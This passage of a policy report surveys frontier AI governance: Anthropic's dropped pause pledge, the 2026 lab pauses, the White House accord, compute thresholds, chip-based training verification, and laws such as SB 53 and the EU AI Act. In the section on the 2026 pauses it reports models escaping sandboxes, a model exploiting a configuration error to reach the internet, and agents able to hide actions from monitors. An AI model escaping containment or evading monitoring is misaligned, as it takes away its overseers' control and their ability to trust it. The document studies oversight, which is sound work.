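In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member said Anthropic wanted to respond more flexibly than a binding commitment would allow. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its own safety work, and Risk Reports, which outside reviewers can examine.

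A serious argument for the change is that if the more careful company stops while less careful ones carry on, the less careful ones will have the most capable models, and the public may be no safer. But Anthropic had rivals when it made the pledge, so competition was no surprise in 2026, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hardest. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The same post reports Anthropic's view that the policy had done some good, including stronger safeguards and the successful introduction of its third level of protection.

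Outside review of the risks of Anthropic's models became somewhat stronger in April, just after the company had withdrawn its promise to stop because of those risks. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that helps choose its board, the power to request external reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. By 8 July 2026, the policy was at version 3.4, its ninth version in less than three years.

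### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work anyway. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment in which it ran. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

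OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the 11-day pause also covered internal use of its frontier models. None of the White House commitments of 2023 would have required the pause.

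Before it resumed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and concluded that no agent could easily reach the internet while hiding its actions from the company's monitors.

OpenAI decided for itself that these repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

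The pauses are evidence that a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for months while its rivals caught up, as Anthropic's old pledge might have required and some outsiders were urging. They also came after a model had got out, whereas under the 2023 policy a pause was supposed to begin before a model became too capable for its safeguards.

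### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, during OpenAI's second pause, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times reported that the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (*Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

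The text is one page long. The law firm Crowell & Moring sets out its four layers of control in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026):

- Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
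- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor.

Monitoring now begins during training, and the companies have promised to stop their models, released or not, from breaking into other people's systems. The 2023 commitments included neither measure. The auditor is also a real addition, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose who assesses it and how. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers sends the findings to the government or the public, or sets a point at which the company must stop training.

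The companies set dates for the work only on 3 December, when they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees "will aim" to hold a meeting on compliance, also by 31 January. The government can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date more easily than it can check most of what companies promised in 2023.

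Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Consumer law could still apply to a false claim about an audit, as in 2023. But the chairman of the FTC, the agency best placed to sue over a broken promise, is one of the four leaders of the task force that Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy. Members of that task force met the companies in December to discuss how to carry out the accord.

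The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and set common standards. One reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own promise was that it would lose ground if it stopped alone. A joint promise could solve that problem because all the companies would stop together. But Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Lab staff and other experts had also identified antitrust law as an obstacle at the workshop in May 2023.

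### From promises to law

The White House described the 2023 commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. On a hopeful reading, that is roughly what happened. Companies tried out tests, thresholds and safety frameworks before any legislator could have written the details. GovAI considers these frameworks a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Crowell & Moring finds many of the accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, and notes that California has passed new laws on validating AI auditors. Lawmakers can more easily require a practice that several companies already follow, because the other companies cannot claim that it is impossible.

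On the other reading, companies keep their promises only while they are easy to keep. OpenAI left its promise to assist a safer rival out of its 2026 principles, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause when it thought competitors would not do the same. Both companies had made these promises for a race in which caution would put them at a disadvantage, but neither promise survived intact until then.

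The two readings are about different parts of the promises. The parts that have become law are mostly written policies, tests, reports and audits, which cost a large company little. The obligation to stop, which would make a company lose its lead, has hardly become law. The closest provision is the acceptable-risk rule in the EU's voluntary code of practice. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will sometimes accept the losses from stopping without a law, but those pauses followed incidents that had made continuing damaging to them too.

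The companies no longer claim that promises are sufficient. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI argues that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and asks Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want such rules, since binding every developer would spare the careful ones the cost of stopping alone.

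## What governments could see of training and internal use

A government can hold a company to a promise or a law only if it knows which models the company is building. In mid-2023, no developer had to tell a government that a large training run had begun. An official who wanted to know what would follow GPT-4 had to ask OpenAI, which could decline to answer. Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and three US states have since created reporting duties, nearly all of which apply only above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold.

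### Why compute became the signal

Regulators would have preferred to hear about dangerous models specifically, but nobody could reliably say before training which models those would be. Compute was the best substitute they had. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips, and engineers can calculate the total from a few facts about the run. For a standard language model, the usual estimate is:

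C = 6ND

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of parameters, which for this purpose means the model's weights.
- D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text.

The 6 is a count of operations. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. A model with 10^12 parameters and 1.7 × 10^13 tokens of training text therefore needs:

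6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, assuming a chip performs at most 10^15 operations a second, achieves 40 percent of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour. A rule that starts at that threshold therefore exempts universities and nearly all companies.

Outsiders can do the same calculation if the developer publishes N and D, but OpenAI published neither for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is twice the EU's later threshold of 10^25 and a fifth of the US threshold of 10^26. The EU's threshold would therefore have covered GPT-4, the most capable public model of mid-2023, while the US threshold would have applied only to a later generation of models.

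Neither figure marks a point at which models become dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition burdens relatively benign models, while too narrow a definition misses some of the models that worried lawmakers.

### Shavit's plan for checking training runs

A reporting duty is of limited use if a company can hide a run or lie about its size. In March 2023, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) The largest runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make and which leave a physical trail. Watching a data centre from outside is not enough, however, because training a harmful model and training a useful one take the same hardware. Shavit's system would work in five steps:

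1. Governments keep a register of who owns each specialised AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.
2. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it, a short code that works as a fingerprint.
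3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and saved versions of the weights along the way.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the stored fingerprints.
5. The developer shows which transcript produced each fingerprint. To confirm it, the two sides rerun short stretches of the training and see whether the weights come out nearly the same.

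Once inspectors trust the transcript, they can check more than the amount of compute, such as whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks. They can also test whether the finished model stays within a limit on what it may do.

Inspectors need only one incriminating chip, so they can leave most of them alone. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 4 percent of them for a year on a run slightly above 10^26 FLOP. If each chip saves a fingerprint about once every ten days, 95 percent of the chips in the run will have saved one within a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore gives the company away with probability q = 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038. The number of inspections n needed to catch it with probability p is:

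n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

For a 90 percent chance, n is about 60. Smaller runs use fewer chips, so they are much harder to find:

| Size of the run to detect | Chips to inspect each year, if the company owns 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP (close to the EU threshold) | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP (slightly above the US threshold) | 60 |

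Shavit's figures guarantee detection only for runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a fingerprint saved before a run reaches the limit does not show that the run broke it. A regulator could compensate by looking for runs half the size of the legal limit.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could find runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as the best of 2023. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Inspections would also burden companies. Chips would have to pause while they saved weights, and in a large run the other chips might have to wait. Each saved version of a model can take up terabytes. Developers would have to keep transcripts of their small runs too, since inspectors could not tell a run's size from its fingerprint alone. Shavit did not estimate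 the total cost, but thought companies would accept an extra 1 percent on their compute bill much more readily than 20 percent.

The main privacy objection is that a transcript contains nearly everything an AI company wants to keep secret. Shavit proposed that the developer hand over only hashes at first. The full transcript would later go into a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, and the inspectors would learn only whether it passed. Companies that did not want inspectors in their data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site. The plan protects trade secrets if such a cluster can be built, but two governments that distrust each other may struggle to agree on whose hardware to use.

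The fifth step was a harder problem because nobody had a secure method for it. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods of verifying training, and a government might forge a transcript even if doing so cost more than the original run. Companies had also bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features. Many chips do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to tell this work apart from training, so some chips would need exemptions.

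The plan also covers only training. Shavit acknowledged that once a model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetected and run them on ordinary hardware. Under it, inspectors in 2023 could have learned that a company had trained a successor to GPT-4, but not that its engineers were using it as an agent. The reporting laws that followed rely on developers to count their own compute instead of using his system.

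### Executive Order 14110

The United States was the first to require notice of training. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company that was developing a model above 10^26 FLOP, or intended to, had to keep the Commerce Department informed about:

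- training that was under way or planned, and how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were protected
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety goals

The threshold was only 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than 12 days.

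The order's reporting duty closed much of the gap that existed in mid-2023. It applied whether or not a company released its model, and officials would learn of a training run while they could still ask questions about it. But the order did not require companies to stop if a test went badly, or to report what they used unreleased models for.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and having them cover training runs planned for the next six months. It never finalized the rule. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the order, which Biden had signed less than 15 months earlier.

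The order is no longer in force, but its threshold of 10^26 FLOP remains the reference point for most state bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The US government has since returned to a voluntary approach. An executive order of June 2026 set up a scheme in which companies can choose to give the government access to models before release, according to CSIS. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finalised the terms in early August but did not publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot judge what officials can see. The Frontier Act, which the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes as the strongest federal proposal so far, came before the House of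 Representatives in July. In December, Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) still described federal policy as a collection of workarounds and quick fixes.

### The EU's two-week notice

The EU now comes closest to requiring the notice that was missing in 2023. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will reach it. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the deadline can fall before training starts. A provider may argue in its notice that its model does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

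The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The duty to notify applies only to models within the Act's scope, which may not include one that the company keeps for itself.

### California's SB 53

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, was much stricter. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of compute costing over $100 million, and required developers to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

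Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), became the basis for Senate Bill 53, which he signed in September 2025. According to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025), it was the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI systems. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

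SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover internal use, including the danger that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the protection of unreleased weights. Companies must also review their risk assessments before using a model extensively internally.

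A large developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This turns some of the voluntary promises of 2023 into duties, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued for a duty to have reasonable safeguards, so that the state could act against a company whose policy was too weak.

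SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If a company found that its unreleased agent could break into well-defended networks, and included that finding in such an assessment, it would have to describe the finding to the state even if no customer ever saw the agent.

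The summaries are limited because the company decides what to assess and how to summarise it. It can also choose a different schedule, as long as the schedule is reasonable and the company informs the office in writing. Three months between summaries is also a long time in this field. California still doesn't require notice when a training run begins, so in that respect SB 53 requires less than Biden's order did.

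Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law, defend this design as a way to produce evidence. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them choose their own methods, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a role in checking it. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and lists what California still has to do:

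- build up its capacity to evaluate models
- make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government
- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research

The last item covers internal use because a company would run such a system itself long before selling it. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the office that receives the summaries, so they know the subject well, but not all of them are independent of it.

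### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a tougher bill than California's. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating amendments, which removed the ban on release and a duty to hire outside evaluators. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes the result as much closer to California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

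Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. From 2028, the law requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement are nearly identical in most other respects.

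| Rule | Threshold | Is training or internal use covered? | Who receives the report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological data | Training, including planned runs; internal use only through test results | Commerce Department | None in the order itself; the Defense Production Act allows small fines or up to a year in prison for wilful refusal |
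| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Training, if the Act covers the model; internal use disputed | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Internal use, through the framework and quarterly summaries; no notice of training | The public for frameworks; Office of Emergency Services for summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
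| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | Largely as in California | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same definitions | Largely as in California | The public and the state, with independent audits from 2028 | Civil penalties, enforced much as in the other two states |

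A $1 million fine is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. If the state laws work, it is mainly because companies do not want a public finding that they misled people about a catastrophic risk. The European fine of 3 percent of revenue could hurt, since it would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

The state laws have support from people who often oppose regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. OpenAI has endorsed the states' approach as the foundation for a national standard. This agreement was possible partly because legislators had removed the clauses that companies most disliked. Despite this support, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes, the federal government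 may challenge or override some of the laws.

### Whistleblowers

Since companies write their own reports, an employee may be the only person who can tell a government that a report is false. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns, give monthly updates to anyone who reports one, and pass the concerns to directors every quarter.

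The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices by chance that an agent has been copying itself to other machines may have to rely on California's general employment law. SB 1047 would have protected contractors as well.

The Illinois law requires a similar anonymous channel, and covered employees there may also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In Europe, a general whistleblower directive applies to the AI Act. New York's legislators included whistleblower protections in an early version of the RAISE Act but removed them. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity, because the protections cost little and give early warning. The omission is odd because the rest of the law depends so heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

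### How well compute tracks danger

According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's threshold covers about six times as many models as the American one. Both counts are outsiders' estimates, because developers of leading models seldom publish how much compute they used. A state official trying to check whether a company was wrongly treating itself as exempt would have the same difficulty.

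The thresholds are also based on the assumption that more capable models take more compute to train. Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a large one, weakens that assumption. If a model with 10^12 parameters generates 10^12 tokens of text, at about 2 operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student model with 10^11 parameters on the text takes another 6 × 10^23. The total, 2.6 × 10^24, is about a quarter of the EU threshold and less than 3 percent of the American one, yet the student may be able to do much of what the larger model can.

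DeepSeek, a Chinese company, drew attention to this in January 2025 when it released its R1 model with smaller distilled versions. A draft of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators removed the clause before the law was final. CSIS thinks they probably realized that a law naming one technique would miss the next. A Michigan bill avoids the problem by basing coverage on spending instead. It covers a model that cost more than $5 million to train if its developer spent over $100 million on training models in the past year. That total would also include the experiments behind a cheap final run.

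Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed, makes total training compute harder to estimate. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning compute toward its total, and the EU does the same for work meant to improve a model before release. But the formula C = 6ND no longer gives the total, because much of the compute goes into generating attempts, and the developer may not know in advance how many it will need. A model could also pass the threshold months after pre-training ended.

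A modest amount of reinforcement learning on programming tasks might improve a model's hacking ability more than a far larger amount of ordinary text would. Shavit anticipated rules to address this, such as a cap on test performance for any model that had received more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code. One of his safeguards against forged transcripts was to have the developer commit to its training data in advance. He pointed out that this is hard to do with reinforcement learning, because the model produces the data during training.

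Some governments can adjust a threshold faster than others as methods improve. The European Commission can change its threshold on its own. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes each year, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the agency cannot make them. An early draft of the bill would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that provision.

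Compute is still a useful measure because it identifies the few companies with the resources to push the frontier before anyone has tested the model. That makes it a good basis for requiring notice, but not for exempting models below the threshold from testing. The revenue test in the state laws is a similar filter, though it could exempt a well-funded laboratory that has no products. Rules based on how people use AI would avoid thresholds altogether, but they can be at least as onerous, according to a second paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They would also apply too late to prevent problems during training.

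Training compute is least informative about internal use. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts, and by running many copies at once. If a company ran 10,000 copies of a model with 10^12 parameters for a month, each producing 100 tokens a second, they would together use about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4. None of it would count towards any threshold in the table, because the company would not be training anything. SB 53's summaries might mention the project if the company had assessed its risks. Only the part of Biden's order on computing clusters would have shown a government where such an operation could take place, since the same chips can train and run models.

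## Proposals for licences and moratoria on development

A company with a duty to report must tell officials that it is training a model, but it does not need their approval to continue. In 2023 some researchers, senators and executives wanted to require companies to get permission before building the most capable systems. Others wanted a temporary halt to development. Congress adopted none of these proposals.

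### The plan in *Frontier AI Regulation*

The most detailed plan came from Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023. It had three building blocks:

- Standards: AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives would write safety rules for frontier models and keep revising them.
- Visibility: regulators would learn about frontier development through disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
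- Compliance: the government would have some means of making developers follow the standards.

For compliance, they described four options, from mild to strict.

| Option | What it means for a developer | When the government can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation and certification | It follows the standards by choice, and an outside body may certify that it does | It can only encourage |
| Supervision | The standards bind it, and an authority can investigate, name offenders, impose fines or shut it out of the market | After a breach |
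| Release licence | It needs permission to offer a model widely | Before release |
| Development licence | It needs permission to build a model | Before training |

Financial regulators already use this kind of supervision. Authorities in the US and the EU publish the names of people they punish for insider trading, and European supervisors can take away a bank's licence. But regulators fine a company after a breach, which is too late if the breach was releasing online a model that helps people make weapons.

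Anderljung and colleagues thought that only the riskiest AI work could justify the two licences, and that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They thought licensing would become reasonable if models began to threaten public safety on a large scale and milder rules looked inadequate.

A release licence resembles the approval a drug company needs before it sells a medicine. It might not be enough for AI, because thieves or the company's own staff may have a model before its release, and a company may never release some models at all. Model weights can also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites against Meta's terms.

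To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess risks before each training run. The government could help smaller companies with the cost. The paper leaves open whether the government would license whole companies or individual projects.

These conditions can only check whether the developer is careful, because the model does not exist yet and its abilities cannot be tested. The company whose chatbot unexpectedly proved to be a capable hacker could have met every condition with an honest but mistaken risk assessment. The licence would have protected the weights, but only later tests would have revealed the chatbot's hacking ability.

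The proposed standards therefore included tests during and after training, with four possible results:

1. The model poses no severe risk, even if people improve it later. It needs no special restrictions.
2. Testers find no severe risk but remain notably unsure. The developer watches the model closely, perhaps for a year, and limits who can get the weights.
3. Some uses are dangerous and others are safe. The developer checks who its customers are and restricts fine-tuning and certain applications.
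4. The model poses severe risks that the developer cannot reliably reduce. It keeps the model unreleased, guards it against theft and considers deleting it.

An example of the fourth result is an assistant that can design a new pathogen and order its manufacture by itself. Further experiments with such a model might need a regulator's approval, which would give the government a second chance to refuse. The restrictions at the third level mostly concern customers, so a company whose hacking agent was placed there could probably have kept using it to write code.

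Anderljung and colleagues also suggested a limit on how far each new model may go beyond the last one known to be safe. One can write it as:

e × C_new ≤ m × C_safe

- C_new is the training compute of the planned model.
- C_safe is the compute of the largest model that tests have found safe.
- e is the gain from better methods. If each operation now achieves twice as much, e is 2.
- m is the largest jump that the standard allows.

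They gave no value for m. If m were 4, methods had doubled in efficiency, and GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP) were the largest safe model, the next model could use up to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A limit like this requires developers to find out what each model does before building the next one, but nobody has to predict it in advance. The limit would fail if a dangerous ability appeared within a single permitted increase in compute.

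### Experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens

Governments license the sale of risky products far more often than their development, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged. They offered two American exceptions.

The first is experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before anyone flies them. Under the regulation the paper cites, the pilot must stay inside an assigned test area until the aircraft has proved controllable, must normally avoid densely populated areas, and may not carry passengers or cargo for payment.

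The test area is much like a sandbox, and the ban on paid cargo may be an even more useful model. A similar rule for AI would let a company test a new agent but not use it to work on the company's own products. This would have settled when testing turns into use, a question the European Parliament's draft left open.

The comparison with aircraft fails at an earlier point, because a certificate is needed to fly an aircraft but not to build one. The equivalent AI rule would require a licence to run a model but not to train it. An aircraft that leaves its test area also shows up on radar, whereas an agent that escapes its sandbox may go unnoticed, as may a copy of its weights.

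The other precedent is the Federal Select Agent Program, whose rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins apply even to those who only possess them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs the program jointly with an inspection service of the Department of Agriculture, and the government keeps a database of who holds which pathogens and toxins. The program is a much better starting point than product law for regulating an AI model that never leaves the company.

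But the programme works from a list of agents already known to be dangerous, such as anthrax, and nobody can list the dangerous models that companies have yet to train. An AI regulator would have to use something like training compute instead, and would register many harmless models as a result. The closest match is a narrower part of the programme's regulations, which requires approval for certain experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, but even there the scientists know which trait they are trying to create.

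### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Before the paper appeared, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government combine licensing and testing "for development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that he had in mind an American or global agency.

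Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power. He said nobody can build a nuclear plant without a licence from the commission that governs how plants are built. Altman agreed that AI needed the same kind of body, with the power to revoke licences. Nuclear licensing is in one respect a better precedent than the rules for aircraft or pathogens, because it covers construction. But engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave from its design, which nobody can do for a frontier model.

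When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", safety tests that a model must pass, and independent audits. One of the tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. But he described the tests as ones to pass before release, so it was unclear what a company would have to show to begin training.

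Senator Jon Ossoff then asked which systems the law should cover. Altman said the easiest answer was a compute threshold that regulators could raise or lower as methods improved. He would prefer to define the systems by ability, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs or help to create new biological agents. A definition based on ability works for a release licence but is circular for a development licence, because the company would have to train the model to learn whether it had needed permission to train it. Anderljung and colleagues recognised this problem and wanted a definition that a developer could apply to a planned model, based on its data, algorithms and compute.

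Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, preferred a model based on the Food and Drug Administration. Before offering a system to about 100 million people, a developer would have to make a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms. An agency would monitor the system after release and could order a recall. Marcus told the senators that Auto-GPT frightened him and that an outside body should want reassurance about such programs. Licensing is hard to apply to Auto-GPT, though. Its makers did not train a model, so a licence to train would not have affected them, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 before Auto-GPT existed.

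Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, was less keen. She wanted "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. She told Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency, though she accepted that some AI tools might need a licence. When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised agency, she answered "absolutely". Senator Mazie Hirono objected that a law based on uses would be hard to apply, because the same tool can write a joke or help commit election fraud.

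According to Pillsbury, at least four senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency that day. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was more guarded. He said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation and warned the witnesses that without scientific expertise in the agency "you guys will run circles around 'em".

### What Matheny asked for

A month earlier, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had made a similar case to the Senate Armed Services Committee. In spoken remarks quoted by Anderljung and colleagues, he called for "a licensing regime" for the models that companies were building and the compute they used. He argued that the government should be able to say that tools above a certain size and ability "can't be freely shared around the world" and must meet security guarantees before release.

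His prepared statement was milder. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) asked for mandatory reports on large computing clusters, training runs and models, and for cloud companies with defence contracts to check the identity of customers who train large models. In June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) proposed to a House committee a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs, the figure that Biden's executive order used four months later. He also wanted American AI projects to assess risks before training, but did not mention a licence.

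Matheny's main concern was proliferation. In a video about the April testimony, Matheny (2023) said he lay awake worrying that AI would be used to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons, most likely with models stolen from the United States or built with American technology. His proposed licence therefore dealt mostly with sharing and security. It would have done less about a company that secured a dangerous agent against theft but used it carelessly.

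The most radical idea in both statements was to build controls into AI chips so that nobody could develop a large model without safeguards. Such chips would enforce a development licence automatically, even abroad. But Matheny listed the idea as a research "moonshot", and no such chip was available in 2023.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

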